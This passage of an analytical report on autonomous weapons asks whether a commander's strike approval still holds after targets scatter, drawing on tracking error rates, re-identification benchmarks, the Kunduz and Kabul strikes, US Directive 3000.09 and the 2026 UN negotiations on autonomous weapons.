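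The weak points are the handovers, when a second drone takes over from the first or when a vehicle disappears under trees and a sensor has to pick it up on the other side. Suppose each handover has a 95 per cent chance of continuing with the right vehicle. After five handovers, the chance that the track is still on that vehicle is 0.95⁵, or 77 per cent. If all eight launchers go through five handovers, about six tracks should still be right, but the chance that all eight are right is only 13 per cent. Keeping a single track 95 per cent reliable over five handovers would require about 99 per cent at each one. (These figures assume that failures are independent. Bad weather could spoil several handovers at once.)

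A failed handover can lose the vehicle, but then the operators at least know they have to find it again. It can also move the track to another vehicle without anyone noticing. If two launchers of the same model enter a wood and one comes out, the screen may show an unbroken line from the approved launcher to one that was never approved. Operators can guard against this by recording every gap in tracking and treating the vehicle as a refound member after any gap in which a switch was possible.

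### Distinctive marks

After a break in the track, the attacker needs a detail that distinguishes the approved vehicle from others of the same model, such as a number, a dent or an unusual load. Researchers call matching such details between images re-identification. It goes further than ordinary target recognition, which the survey *Fifty Years of SAR Automatic Target Recognition* (2025) defines for radar as detecting a target and assigning it to a category.

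Most of the published work uses civilian traffic. In *Generalization Limits in Vehicle Re-Identification*, Ben Mabrouk, Tadros and colleagues (2026) noticed that the usual tests make the software look better than it is, because for at least 90 per cent of the vehicles in two common test sets, the training images included several others of the same type, colour and model. They therefore trained three leading methods on saloon cars, vans and a few other types, and tested them separately on types left out of training, including lorries and buses. Each method had to rank a collection of images by similarity to a given vehicle. The score, again mean average precision, is 100 if all the other images of that vehicle come first.

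On the larger test set, the results were:

| Images compared | Vehicle types seen in training | Types not seen in training |
|---|---|---|
| Front and rear views mixed | 98.6–99.1 | 65.7–70.0 |
| Same view | 99.1–99.8 | 79.6–84.2 |
| Opposite views | 96.9–97.9 | 50.2–56.6 |

A military launcher would normally be an unseen type for software trained on road traffic. It may also leave the box with its rear to the camera and reappear facing it, so a scratch on the tailgate would not help identify it. The scores measure how well the software sorts images, not the probability that a particular match is right. In one respect the test is easier than the search at 06:40, because the right vehicle is always in the collection. In the search, launcher 3 may not be among the launchers the munition has found, and its software has to be able to recognise that.

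Two other benchmarks come closer to the conditions of a search. *Front-to-Back* (2026) uses road footage in which a vehicle leaves the front camera's view and, after a blind interval, reappears among at least three candidates in the rear camera's view. Models and people choose from the same candidates, so their results can be compared directly. *VisDrone-ReID* (2026) uses drone images, in which changes of scale, high viewpoints and motion blur make small marks harder to use. Neither deals with crews who repaint numbers or swap covers to avoid recognition.

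### A second source

Independent evidence can help with both problems. RAND's *Meeting the Challenge of Elusive Ground Targets* proposes sensors that aircraft drop along likely routes. Seismic sensors would detect a moving vehicle, and acoustic sensors would compare its engine sound with a database. That could expose a dummy with a heater but no engine. But if the database holds only one recording for each model, a match shows only that the vehicle is probably a launcher. Showing that it is launcher 3 would require an earlier recording of that particular launcher.

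A source of information that distinguishes the approved group from other vehicles can help more than a large improvement in image recognition. Suppose the battery's vehicles transmit a characteristic radio signal, which the munition detects from 90 per cent of the approved launchers and wrongly attributes to 5 per cent of other vehicles. If the munition strikes only when both the image and the signal match, and image errors and signal errors are independent, the expected matches in the full circle are 6.8 approved launchers, 0.6 newcomers and one lorry. The approved share of matches rises from 19 to 81 per cent with the original image software. Without the signal, making that software ten times better at rejecting lorries would raise the share to 36 per cent.

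The check makes the munition miss slightly more of the approved launchers. The enemy can also defeat it by switching off the radios or fitting the same ones to other batteries. Staff must have recorded the signal and linked it to these eight vehicles before losing sight of them.

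## What has happened when approved targets moved or were lost from view?

The best-documented mistakes of this kind, in Kunduz in 2015 and Kabul in 2021, involved human-controlled weapons. American crews struck the wrong target despite having live video and people to consult, and the US military investigated both strikes. Much less is documented about weapons that search for targets by themselves.

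### The Kunduz hospital, 2015

At the end of September 2015 the Taliban captured the Afghan city of Kunduz. American special forces and Afghan units fought their way back in and held a police compound. On the night of 2 October, Afghan special forces planned to clear an Afghan security service compound about 500 metres away, which the Americans could not see from their position. An AC-130U gunship, which circles over a battle and fires cannon from its side, came to support them.

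The gunship instead destroyed the main building of a trauma hospital run by the medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF). According to U.S. Forces-Afghanistan's *Investigation Report of the Airstrike on the Medecins Sans Frontieres* (2016), the crew watched the hospital for 68 minutes and then fired 211 rounds in half an hour. The investigators counted 30 dead and 37 wounded. MSF later put the death toll at 42, including 14 of its staff.

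The intended target had not moved, but the crew had trouble finding it. Earlier in the night the gunship had avoided a threat from the ground, and the defensive measures its commander took in response left the crew less able to locate targets precisely. The mistake then developed in six steps:

1. The air controller with the ground troops radioed coordinates that came from the Afghans. When the camera operator pointed the gunship's camera there, he saw a field. It was 329 metres west of the right building.
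2. The operator searched nearby and found a large compound about 300 metres from the field, which was the hospital. A colleague entered its position in the fire-control system because it was "most likely what it is".
3. The navigator reported the mismatch and asked whether this compound was the objective. Fifteen seconds later the controller said yes, after the ground commander had checked with the Afghans. Neither the controller nor the commander could see the compound.
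4. The gunship later moved directly over the city, where its sensors worked better. The operator entered the coordinates again, and this time the camera showed the right building. He told the crew he wanted to be "100% sure that this is the correct compound" before they declared anyone hostile.
5. The navigator did not pass this on. He told the controller that the coordinates led to an open field, which was the earlier and less accurate result, and asked for a description.
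6. The controller described a walled compound with several buildings and an arched gate on the north side. The hospital had a covered gate on its north side, while the security facility had a vehicle gate only on the south. The crew decided that the hospital was the objective.

The description matched the wrong compound better than the right one, so checking it made the crew more confident in their mistake. One crew member later wrote that they had known "with 100% certainty" that the camera was on the objective. The coordinates were for the right building, but by then the crew trusted the description more.

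The ground commander's approval of an attack on the Afghans' objective was also faulty. He heard gunfire and believed it had pinned down the Afghan convoy near the objective. The convoy was 9 km away and not under attack, and U.S. Forces-Afghanistan found that his order broke the rules of engagement. Even if the crew had aimed correctly, they would have hit a building that he had no authority to order them to attack in those circumstances.

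Several people could have stopped the strike. The navigator could have reported the second camera check, and either he or the pilot could have insisted on comparing coordinates. The hospital had been on the military's no-strike list for almost a year, and at least 35 people had received its location by email. The air headquarters emailed the list to the gunship, but the aircraft's data link failed and nobody confirmed receipt. For over an hour only the crew knew the coordinates of the compound they were watching. The crew sent the coordinates to headquarters at 02:07, one minute before opening fire, and nobody there acknowledged or plotted them.

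Hospital staff began telephoning at about 02:19. An operations centre then asked the crew whether their fire was affecting the trauma centre "to the south", assuming they were shooting at something else. The crew replied that all their fire was landing in and around the T-shaped building in the compound. That building was the hospital, but firing continued until 02:38.

The military identified 16 people for possible disciplinary action. According to U.S. Central Command's *Summary of the Airstrike on the MSF Trauma Center in Kunduz, Afghanistan*, the commander in Afghanistan concluded that some of them had failed to comply with the law of armed conflict, but that this was not a war crime because it was unintentional. The Intercept's *Pentagon Denies War Crimes Allegations in Kunduz Hospital Killings* (2016) notes that some interpretations of international law differ on whether a lack of intent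 rules out a war crime.

When the coordinates led to an empty place, the crew searched a wider area and took the best match, much as the munition does in the launcher example. But the case doesn't show whether a machine would have done better or worse. Software could have compared the aim point with the no-strike list instantly, but only if the list had reached the aircraft. It would have repeated the camera check only if someone had programmed it to.

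Kunduz shows a weakness in having a person confirm each strike, the safeguard that most of the lawyers would accept. The crew asked for confirmation several times and received it each time, but the people confirming were relying on a description and could not see the building, so their confirmation added little. The controller needed the gunship's picture or the coordinates of the compound it was watching to compare with what he knew.

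### The Kabul drone strike, 2021

In August 2021, American forces were evacuating people from Kabul airport. ISIS-K, the Afghan branch of Islamic State, had killed 13 US service members and more than 100 civilians in an attack there, and the American forces expected another. General Kenneth McKenzie, who commanded US forces in the region, described what happened next in a briefing published by U.S. Central Command (2021).

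Intelligence reports warned that the next attack would involve a white Toyota Corolla and pointed to a compound that ISIS-K planners were using. On the morning of 29 August, as many as six drones watched the compound. At 08:52 a white Corolla arrived. Two men got out and received a bag from a third, and the car drove off. The drones followed it around the city for eight hours. At 16:51 the driver backed into a courtyard about 3 km from the airport, closer than he had come all day. Two minutes later a missile hit the car, killing ten civilians, seven of them children.

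The team had approved a strike on this particular car as an imminent threat, under the rules for self-defence, and they never lost sight of it. When a reporter asked whether they had confused two cars, McKenzie replied that they had chosen this one because it visited the compound and had followed it throughout the day. In the terms of the launcher example, the team tracked the car as a member of the group, but it had never belonged to that group.

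McKenzie still considered the intelligence about the compound good, since ISIS-K fired rockets from there less than a day later. If he was right, the team wrongly applied accurate intelligence about the compound to a car that had stopped there briefly. They then interpreted the rest of the day accordingly. The men visited an office that turned out to belong to an aid organisation, Nutrition and Education International, and later loaded the boot with items that the team took for explosives. According to the *New York Times*' account of the released investigation papers, quoted in Fox News' *Afghan family continue to mourn lives lost in botched US drone strike*, analysts had concluded that one package held explosives from its size and how carefully people handled it, and that the driver's erratic route was an attempt to avoid surveillance.

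Eight hours of this should have added very little certainty, because behaviour that is as likely from an aid worker as from a bomber leaves the odds unchanged, however much of it is seen. Axios' *Pentagon review finds no violation of law in drone strike* (2021) reported that Lieutenant General Sami Said, the Air Force inspector general, reviewed the strike and blamed "execution errors combined with confirmation bias and communication breakdowns". McKenzie stressed that eight hours of observation meant the strike was not rushed, but he also said the team had no time to study the normal pattern of life.

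The car's surroundings did change. The team waited until the car had parked, partly to reduce the danger to civilians, and believed the courtyard was clear. The inspector general found that video from two minutes before launch showed a child in the compound, but according to CBS News nobody noticed the child at the time. One person involved learned only about 25 minutes after the strike that civilians had been in the courtyard, according to a passage quoted in the Washington Examiner's *New documents show US knew botched Afghan strike killed civilians within hours*.

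The people best placed to stop the strike were in the strike cell, which was in Qatar, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. Any of them who had seen the child, or questioned why the car was suspect, could have objected before launch. Senior officers publicly defended the strike until McKenzie acknowledged the mistake on 17 September. Said's investigation found no violation of law and no negligence.

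Unbroken tracking can keep an approved target in view after a group disperses, but it doesn't correct mistakes people made about the target at the start. In the Kabul strike, a perfect tracking system would have guided the missile to the same car. Software that detects people might have flagged the child whom the human observers missed, but the published findings include no test of this.

### The Tomahawk anti-ship missile

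In the 1980s the US Navy had an anti-ship version of the Tomahawk missile, designed to deal with a target that moves after launch. It could reach a ship roughly 450 km away, far beyond the horizon, so the crew had to rely on a position reported by someone else. At about 880 km/h, the flight took half an hour. A warship sailing at 30 knots covers some 28 km in that time, so it could be anywhere in a circle of about 2,500 km² when the missile arrived.

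The missile therefore flew to the area where the ship should be and searched it in a programmed pattern, using its own radar and a receiver for other ships' radar signals. The crew had approved an attack on one ship, but the missile might find another warship or a merchant vessel. Once the missile was over the horizon, nobody on the launching ship could see which ship it was homing in on.

The Tomahawk doesn't fit neatly on either side of Sari's distinction between a preselected target and a category to search for. The crew preselected a ship, but the missile had no certain way of recognising that ship among others. As with the launchers, whether it hit the chosen target depended heavily on what else was in the area.

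In *Army of None* (2018), the former Pentagon official Paul Scharre regards the missile as the first fully autonomous weapon to enter service. The navy withdrew it in the early 1990s without ever firing it in combat, so there is no record of how often it would have hit the wrong ship. The missile is evidence only that a navy accepted that risk in a weapon's design.

### Kargu-2 munitions in Libya, 2020

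The Kargu-2, a small armed quadcopter made by the Turkish company STM, became famous through a few sentences in a March 2021 report by the UN Panel of Experts on Libya, which monitors the arms embargo there. The panel described how forces allied with the Tripoli government, which Turkey supported, drove back commander Khalifa Haftar's troops in 2020.

The panel wrote that drones "or" lethal autonomous weapon systems such as the Kargu-2, along with other loitering munitions, hunted down and remotely engaged supply convoys and retreating troops. It added that the autonomous systems were programmed to attack without a data connection to an operator, and called this a true "fire, forget and find" capability.

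Those sentences don't mention any deaths caused by a Kargu-2 or identify a strike in which one chose its own target. The "or" leaves unclear which weapon hit which convoy, and "remotely engaged" could describe a drone under a pilot's control. A description of a weapon's programming also doesn't show which mode the crew used on a given day.

Some news reports went further and said that a drone had attacked people without orders, perhaps for the first time. Others treated deaths as established. STM's chief executive denied that the drone had acted without orders, saying that it could not select and attack a target unless an operator pressed a button. He had an obvious interest in saying so, and pressing a button could mean approving one vehicle as a target or only starting a search.

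Retreating troops are a good example of a group that disperses after an approval, but nobody has published what was approved in Libya. It is unknown whether a commander selected particular convoys, everyone in retreat, or anything that matched a target profile. It is also unknown how the munitions found their targets or whether anyone could have called them off. The case supports the claim that such weapons were present in Libya, but it provides very little evidence about whether their strikes stayed within what a human had approved.

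### Drones in Ukraine that lose their radio link

Most small attack drones in Ukraine have a pilot who steers by live video. Jamming can cut the link, as can hills and buildings when the drone descends towards its target. Developers have responded by adding a small onboard computer. The pilot marks a vehicle on the screen, and the software follows that part of the image and steers the drone into the vehicle, even if the link fails.

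The Ukrainian company The Fourth Law claims its module can take over guiding a drone for about the last 500 metres. Auterion, an American-German company, announced in July 2025 that it would supply Ukraine with 33,000 guidance kits under a Pentagon contract. It claims the kits let drones hit moving targets despite jamming.

In March 2025, Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute, estimated that drone attacks succeed 10 to 20 per cent of the time without autonomous navigation and about 70 to 80 per cent of the time with it. These figures did not come from a controlled trial. They concern whether the drone hits its target, but someone counting only explosions could record a strike on a neighbouring vehicle as a success.

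When a drone holds a target that its pilot has marked, little time passes between the human approval and the strike. At 100 km/h a drone covers 500 metres in 18 seconds, during which a launcher driving at 30 km/h moves 150 metres. The pilot has seen this vehicle and its surroundings moments before the strike. A civilian can still walk up to it, but has far less time to do so than in the half-hour of the launcher example.

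There is also some evidence of a different case, drones that choose a new target themselves. In June 2025 Ukraine's military intelligence service described a Russian attack drone called the V2U, which it said could use artificial intelligence to search for and select targets by itself. The service belongs to one side in the war, although it had reason to study the hardware closely. It described what the drone can do but did not document a strike in which the drone chose the target.

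The two kinds of drone can share a camera, a computer and much of their software, but they differ in what they do if the marked vehicle disappears behind smoke or passes a similar one. If the software then looks for the nearest similar vehicle instead of aborting, it has begun selecting a target itself. Someone who sees only the impact can't tell whether this happened. An investigator would need the image that the pilot marked, the drone's later images and a record of any moment when the software lost its target.

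### Three ways an approval fails

An approval can be wrong from the start, as in Kabul. It can become outdated if the target is the right one but its position or surroundings have changed. Or a crew can apply it to a similar-looking target, as in Kunduz, where the approval was for a different compound. More than one of these errors can occur in the same strike. The Kunduz commander was also wrong about the convoy, and in Kabul the team's belief that the courtyard was clear did not match the video.

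The distinction matters because a safeguard against one failure may do nothing about another:

| Failure | What could catch it | What would not |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong from the start | Independent evidence of what the target is, before approval | Better tracking of the same target |
| Gone stale | A new look at the target and its surroundings just before the strike | Proof that it is still the same object |
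| Transferred to a lookalike | An unbroken track, a distinctive mark or a reliable check of location | Another comparison with a description that both objects fit |

The public record probably distorts how common each failure seems. The strikes in Kunduz and Kabul became widely known because the dead were civilians, and because hospital staff, relatives and journalists could contradict the military's account. If a munition destroys a newly arrived launcher instead of one of the approved eight, the attacker sees a burning launcher, normally records a success, and has little reason to check which launcher it was.

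## What limits do military policy and treaty drafts place on an approval?

A strike on a newcomer exceeds the approval only if the approval had a limit that excluded the newcomer. The law of armed conflict doesn't set that limit, because it lets attackers choose among lawful targets. The limit could come from military policy, a future treaty on autonomous weapons, or the commander's own order.

### US Directive 3000.09

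US Directive 3000.09 contains some of the most specific public requirements for what a weapon must do after launch. Sari (2026) still cites the edition of 25 January 2023, which suggests that no later revision has replaced it. The requirements cover a weapon's design, testing and training, so they affect a munition's capabilities before any commander chooses to use it.

Weapons must complete engagements "within a timeframe and geographic area" consistent with what the commander and operator intend. The 2012 edition mentioned only time. If the commander in the example approved strikes in the box until 06:30, munitions that arrive at 06:40 are too late, and a launcher 10 km away is outside the approved area. If the order contains no time or area, staff have to infer what the commander intended from the target package, and they could easily disagree about whether that included the surrounding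 countryside.

A weapon that cannot meet these constraints must "terminate the engagement" or obtain further input from the operator before continuing. At 06:40 a munition with a working link could request that input, but one without a link would have to stop, because the operator's silence doesn't count as input. If a munition finds a newcomer inside the box at 06:20, the limits on time and area do not require it to stop, because it is still within both. The directive also refers to other operational constraints, which could include "only these eight vehicles" if the commander specifies it.

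Another requirement is that a semi-autonomous weapon on an uncrewed platform with "degraded or lost communications" must not select and engage targets that an authorised operator had not already selected. An operator selected the eight launchers as a group, so the munition may continue against them after losing its link, but it may not attack a launcher that arrives later. If other launchers are in the area, a munition that recognises launchers only by type can comply only by aborting.

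This rule does not extend to weapons that the US military classes as autonomous. Most of those need approval from senior officials before formal development and again before they enter service, although the deputy secretary of defense can waive the review for urgent military need. Once such a weapon has passed review, it may keep choosing launchers after its link fails, as long as it stays within the intended time, area and other constraints. Whether a munition may strike a newcomer could therefore depend on how the military classified it.

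### British and Chinese policy

In its 2022 policy, *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible*, the British Ministry of Defence opposes weapons that would operate without "meaningful and context-appropriate human involvement throughout their lifecycle", but it doesn't prescribe one form of involvement for every weapon. It gives the example of a warship whose defences may have to fire on incoming hypersonic missiles faster than a person could react.

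A British commander could therefore argue for a live operator in one attack and preset limits in another. The scattered launchers are a harder case to defend than the warship, because the 40 minutes between approval and strike leave time for a person to look again. But the policy doesn't specify when an approval expires, or what a munition must do if it finds the box empty.

China set out its position in a working paper submitted to the GGE in July 2022, which is a diplomatic document, not an instruction to its forces. China would ban only "unacceptable" autonomous weapons, which it defines by five characteristics. One is that nobody can terminate the weapon once it has started. Acceptable weapons remain under human control, and people can suspend them at any time.

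Taken literally, that last condition is stricter than the American rule on lost communications, because nobody can suspend a munition whose link the enemy has jammed. But on the usual reading, China would call a weapon unacceptable only if it had all five characteristics. A jammed munition with a reliable target profile would then fit neither category.

### The GGE's report of September 2026

The GGE's final report is the closest thing to an international standard, though its provisions are not binding. The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026), an AFP story, reports that 128 countries agreed to it. The Chair summarised the provisions the following week, and delegations gave their own accounts of them, in a meeting recorded in a software-generated transcript, the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*.

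According to the Chair's summary, the report requires control and human judgement to ensure compliance with the law, and specifies how people exercise them. Italy added that people may do so "directly or indirectly". Indirect control could include limits that a commander sets before launch, so the report probably doesn't require anyone to confirm each strike.

The word order may matter too. On 4 September, Human Rights Watch (2026) urged delegations to attach "human" to both "judgment" and "control". The Chair, the United States and Turkey all spoke of "control and human judgment", in which "human" describes only "judgment". If the report uses the same wording, a government could argue that a munition's programmed limits are sufficient control, provided a person used judgment in setting them.

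Turkey came close to addressing groups that disperse after approval. According to the United Nations transcript, it said before the report's adoption that paragraph 36(d) does not preclude "autonomous functions performed within mission parameters previously authorized by a human being". Its examples were self-protection and navigation, but the argument could extend to strikes. It would then cover a launcher that arrived after the approval if the parameters were "launchers in this district", but not if they were "these eight launchers".

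France said the report omitted, among other matters, limits on a system's ability to modify its own mission parameters. A munition that widens its search after finding no target in the search box would be modifying its own parameters.

**Target, time and area.** In December 2025 the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025) included limits on types of target, duration, area and the number of engagements. By July the Chair had removed a restriction to objects that are military by nature. Neither his summary of the final report nor France's mentions limits on time, area or the number of strikes. The summaries may have left those limits out, but two delegations' complaints give further reason to doubt that they remain. Panama regretted the loss of practical guidance on applying human judgement and control, and Austria complained of deleted paragraphs and fundamental changes that a few delegations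 had brought in at the last minute.

The limit in paragraph 32 probably survived. The July draft of that paragraph prohibited the use of autonomous weapons if people cannot anticipate and limit their effects in an attack as the law requires. Turkey still listed the paragraph among the report's mandatory provisions on the day of adoption. A crew that sent munitions to search 1,257 km² without knowing what traffic was there would have trouble meeting this requirement, but it might meet it if the search area were a small, empty moor.

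The June draft called for legal assessment "by a human". In the Lieber Institute's *Target Selection by Machines* (2026), Sari urged the GGE to make clear that a person must answer for the assessment but need not perform all of it. The final report may not have settled the matter. Turkey said the references to control and human judgement create no new legal standard and don't require constant, direct human control. The United States said the GGE still needed to work out how existing rules apply to these weapons.

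The July draft also required autonomous weapons to be adequately predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable. Sari treats these as conditions for delegating a check to a machine, meaning that the operator must be able to anticipate how the system will perform the check and account for the result afterwards. For the launchers, this would mean recording which vehicle each munition struck and what led it there. Without that record, the attacker may never learn that a munition hit a newcomer.

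### What the ICRC would add

In its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), the ICRC supported the July draft as a basis for negotiations but proposed two more paragraphs. One would ban autonomous weapons that target people, including any "triggered by the presence, proximity or contact of one or more persons". The other would restore the rule restricting targets to military objectives by nature.

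The ICRC's reasons for the first paragraph go beyond the danger to civilians. It struggles to imagine realistic combat in which such weapons would not create a significant risk of unlawful attacks, including on wounded or surrendering soldiers. It also warns that police, who may use force only when absolutely necessary, could use them, and that armed groups or criminals could acquire or misuse them.

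| Issue | GGE text | ICRC's position in August 2026 | Effect in the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| People as targets | No ban in the July draft | Add a ban | A launcher profile is allowed, but a profile of the crew is not |
| Objects as targets | July draft no longer limited to military objectives by nature | Restore the limit | Any enemy launcher qualifies; a borrowed civilian lorry does not |
| Unforeseeable effects | Prohibited by paragraph 32 | Keep the paragraph | May rule out a search of the whole circle |
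| Human judgement and control | Required, directly or indirectly | Keep the detailed measures in paragraph 36 | Limits set before launch may be enough |
| Time and area | Limits in the December draft, not mentioned in the Chair's summary | Strict limits, as in its position paper | Fewer unapproved vehicles within reach |
| Legal assessment | "By a human" in the June draft, with two possible readings | By people, before activation | The crew must assess every foreseeable strike |

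Even with both of the ICRC's paragraphs, the text would allow a strike on a newly arrived launcher, because it is as military by nature as the eight in the package. The two paragraphs protect people and civilian objects, but they don't determine which enemy launchers a commander has approved.

### The Review Conference of November 2026

States could have started negotiating binding rules at the Seventh Review Conference of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, held in Geneva from 16 to 20 November 2026. Human Rights Watch, Amnesty International and the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots asked them to agree a treaty protocol within a year. The conference instead gave the government experts a mandate to work on an instrument in 2027 and 2028, according to Anews, a Turkish news outlet. The experts are due to recommend its legal form in 2028.

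Julien Thöni, the Swiss ambassador who presided, said that some delegations had objected to the word "negotiate", so the mandate uses "develop" instead (Yeni Şafak, *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*). Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN disarmament chief, insisted that a binding instrument was still possible, though the secretary-general had wanted one by the end of 2026.

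The United States reportedly opposed binding rules, although in September it had praised the GGE's paragraphs on control and human judgement as critical advances. It asked for a multi-year mandate, with more meetings and subgroups on legal and technical questions, and for voluntary exchanges on how states apply the law to these weapons.

**Russia** told the preparatory committee that it saw no convincing argument for additional restrictions. It accepted that human control matters but wanted each state to decide what form it takes. Under that approach, Russia could decide for itself whether a 06:00 approval was enough for a strike at 06:40. Citing *The Guardian*, LB.ua's *Росія заблокувала домовленість про обмеження автономної зброї під час переговорів в ООН* (2026) reported that Russia had obstructed stricter limits by drawing out the talks.

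Seven countries, including Brazil, Austria and New Zealand, formally proposed negotiating a treaty, according to NetNewsLedger's *UN-backed talks extend autonomous weapons discussions without binding rules* (2026). Many more were sympathetic, but the published counts measure different things. In August, Stop Killer Robots (2026) counted more than 70 states ready to negotiate on the basis of the GGE's text, and it later counted over 95 that expressed support for a treaty during the conference. In October, 163 states had backed a resolution in a UN General Assembly committee calling for negotiations. None of these majorities was enough, because the convention works by consensus.

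The ICRC had asked for negotiations in 2027 and called the outcome a missed opportunity. According to Anews, its statement urged states to find a way to do what the 163 had called for. One alternative forum is the General Assembly, where a few opponents could not block a vote, but a treaty made there might not include the states with the most advanced weapons.

The Geneva process is unlikely to produce new binding limits before 2028, and any protocol would bind only the states that joined it. In the meantime, a commander who wants an approval to exclude newcomers has to write that into the order.

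### An approval with its limits written in

Suppose the commander expects the launchers to scatter and gives the following approval at 06:00. The whole example is invented, including the figures.

- **Vehicles covered.** Launchers 1 to 8 in the target package, and no others. A munition may strike only a vehicle that matches the launcher profile and is within 60 m of a position sent in the last five seconds. The positions come from drone operators who have tracked one of the eight without a break since 06:00.
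- **Area.** A circle of 5 km radius around the centre of the box, excluding everything within 500 m of a village, school or clinic marked on the map.
- **Expiry.** 06:50.
- **Maximum number of strikes.** Eight, counting misses.
- **Breaking off.** A munition turns away if it detects a person or a civilian vehicle within 200 m of its target. A drone operator who sees civilians or a surrendering crew cancels the strike.
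- **Return to a person.** If a track breaks, if a launcher enters an excluded zone, or if friendly troops report capturing a launcher, the decision on that vehicle returns to the commander or a named deputy with the same authority. No munition may strike it until that person has decided.

The first limit is needed because the munition cannot tell one launcher from another. The drone operator keeps track of which vehicle is which, and the munition only has to find a launcher at the position it receives. The 60 m allows for movement, since a launcher at 40 km/h covers about 56 m in five seconds. If two launchers are less than 60 m apart, the munition could still hit the wrong one, so the operator should withhold the position until they move farther apart.

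The area is a compromise, because staff can study 79 km² in advance far more thoroughly than 1,257 km², but a launcher that drives straight out from the middle of the box at 30 km/h leaves the circle by 06:20.

Suppose that at 06:45 a munition encounters each of the four finds inside the circle. The approved vehicle in changed circumstances has been under continuous observation, and either it is beside a clinic marked on the map or its crew is surrendering. Each row of the table shows which finds the munition could attack if only that row's limit applied.

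| Limit | Tracked member | Refound member | Newcomer | Approved vehicle in changed circumstances |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicles covered | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Area | Yes | Yes | Yes | Not beside the clinic; yes if the crew is surrendering elsewhere |
| Expiry | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Maximum strikes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Breaking off | Yes, with nobody nearby | Yes, with nobody nearby | Yes, with nobody nearby | No, if the sensor or operator notices the people |
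| Return to a person | Yes | Only if the person approves | Yes, because it had no track to break | Beside the clinic, only if the person approves; yes if the crew is surrendering |
| All limits together | Yes, with nobody nearby | Only with renewed approval | No | No, unless everyone misses the people and the clinic is not on the map |

Only the limit on vehicles prevents the munitions from attacking the newcomer. If the commander left it out, the order would still include an area, an expiry time, a maximum and rules for breaking off, but the munitions could destroy eight launchers that nobody had approved. The limits in the GGE's December draft (types of target, duration, area and number of engagements) likewise reduce the number of unapproved vehicles a munition could reach but do not distinguish those vehicles from approved ones.

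The changed circumstances are the least certain part of the table. A clinic that opened in a tent the day before won't be on the map, and its patients may be out of the camera's view, so the order also relies on an operator who watches the surroundings and can cancel.

### Renewed approval

Suppose a launcher comes out of a wood at 06:43, three minutes after its track broke. The commander could try to establish that it is one of the eight, perhaps from a dent that the drone filmed earlier. But a commander with the authority to approve new targets could instead treat it as a new target. The commander would then have to ask whether it is an enemy launcher, what is around it, and whether a strike would be worth the expected harm. These questions can be easier to answer than whether it is launcher 3.

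A renewed approval of this kind can also cover a vehicle that arrived after the first approval. It is a new decision about the vehicle in view, so the commander needs current pictures and the position the munition will attack. Asking the commander by radio whether "the launcher" is still approved would repeat the mistake made at Kunduz, where people who could not see the building confirmed that it was the target. After the commander approves, a drone operator has to follow the vehicle again and send its position, because the munition can still recognise only the vehicle's type.

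### If the enemy jams the link

The military objection is that none of this works when the enemy jams communications. Staff stop receiving pictures, the munition cannot transmit a request for a decision, and the launchers escape. Sari argues that even with a working link, returning control to a person before each engagement is "operationally self-defeating" because it slows the attack.

But even when jamming prevents a renewal, the order can make the old approval lapse by default. Under the order above, a munition may strike only while fresh positions keep arriving and only before 06:50. If the positions stop, the permission ends after five seconds without anyone sending a message. The expiry time also works without a link because the clock is on board.

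The opposite default is to let the approval stand until someone cancels it. If jamming then cuts the link, the munition can still strike but the operator can't cancel the approval, even after seeing a bus pull up beside launcher 5.

If approvals lapse by default, an enemy who learns of the rule can protect launchers with a jammer. If jamming covers three of the eight launchers, those three survive unless the attacker finds another way to strike them, and they may fire their missiles at a city at 07:00. The deaths there would be part of the harm caused by the rule. The attacker may also lose three munitions, which have to land, return or destroy themselves somewhere safe.

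A commander could reduce the losses by letting the permission remain valid for a short time after the link is lost. The munition would then search for its launcher within the distance the launcher could have covered. The table is based on the earlier assumptions about speed, traffic and recognition, including the 1 per cent error rate on lorries, and on the further assumption that the other seven approved launchers are elsewhere.

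| Minutes since the last position | Search area | Matches that are the approved launcher |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.4 km² | 96% |
| 2 | 5.6 km² | 87% |
| 5 | 35 km² | 52% |
| 10 | 140 km² | 21% |

Certainty falls faster for a launcher that has driven off alone than it did for the whole group, because it is the only approved vehicle in its circle. Five minutes after staff lost sight of all eight launchers, 89 per cent of matches were approved vehicles, since all eight were in the same circle.

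On these figures, a one-minute grace period creates little doubt about which vehicle the munition will hit, but more about what surrounds it, because the launcher may have moved 667 m and stopped beside a house that nobody has checked. The extra minute is therefore easier to justify on a moor than in a village.

The commander can also delay the decision as long as possible. If an operator marks the launcher when the drone is 500 m away, as pilots do with some drones in Ukraine, the situation has only about 18 seconds to change, even if the enemy then jams the link. The link still has to work until the operator marks the launcher, so this doesn't help where the enemy jams the whole approach.

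If losing the launchers would be unacceptable, the commander can give category approval from the start, with a defined area and a fixed expiry time. The munitions would then need no link to tell approved vehicles from newcomers, but the commander would need the authority to accept possible civilian harm anywhere in the area.

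## Does an earlier approval still give meaningful human control and responsibility?

A carefully worded order can settle which vehicles a munition may strike, but it leaves open whether a person still controls the strike 40 minutes later and who is responsible if it goes wrong. Most of the debate uses the phrase "meaningful human control". The philosopher Wood (2026) credits it to Richard Moyes, whose organisation Article 36 used it in 2013 when it called on the British government to regulate autonomous weapons. The GGE has since moved to other wording, but the theories behind the phrase are still the fullest attempts to explain what control requires.

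The word "meaningful" excludes empty forms of control. *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems* (Horowitz and Scharre, 2015) describes a person in a room who must press a button whenever a light bulb comes on. If each press fires a weapon, a human has fired it, but without knowing anything about what it will hit.

The commander in the example knew a good deal about the eight launchers at 06:00. But they scattered 22 minutes before the weapon was launched, so the crew had time to learn of the change. The launchers may also move after the weapon is launched, when perhaps nobody can see them. Changes after launch are acceptable under some theories of control, but a crew's failure to heed changes before launch is excusable under few.

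### Control over each attack

Roff and Moyes argue in their 2016 briefing paper, *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, that a person must control each individual attack. They place that control at the tactical level, with the people closest to the fighting. If the commander in the example is a joint force commander, the 06:00 approval is therefore not enough, and somebody nearer the launch must also judge the attack. A weapon may not go from one attack to the next unless a person has judged the new attack under the law and orders the weapon to proceed.

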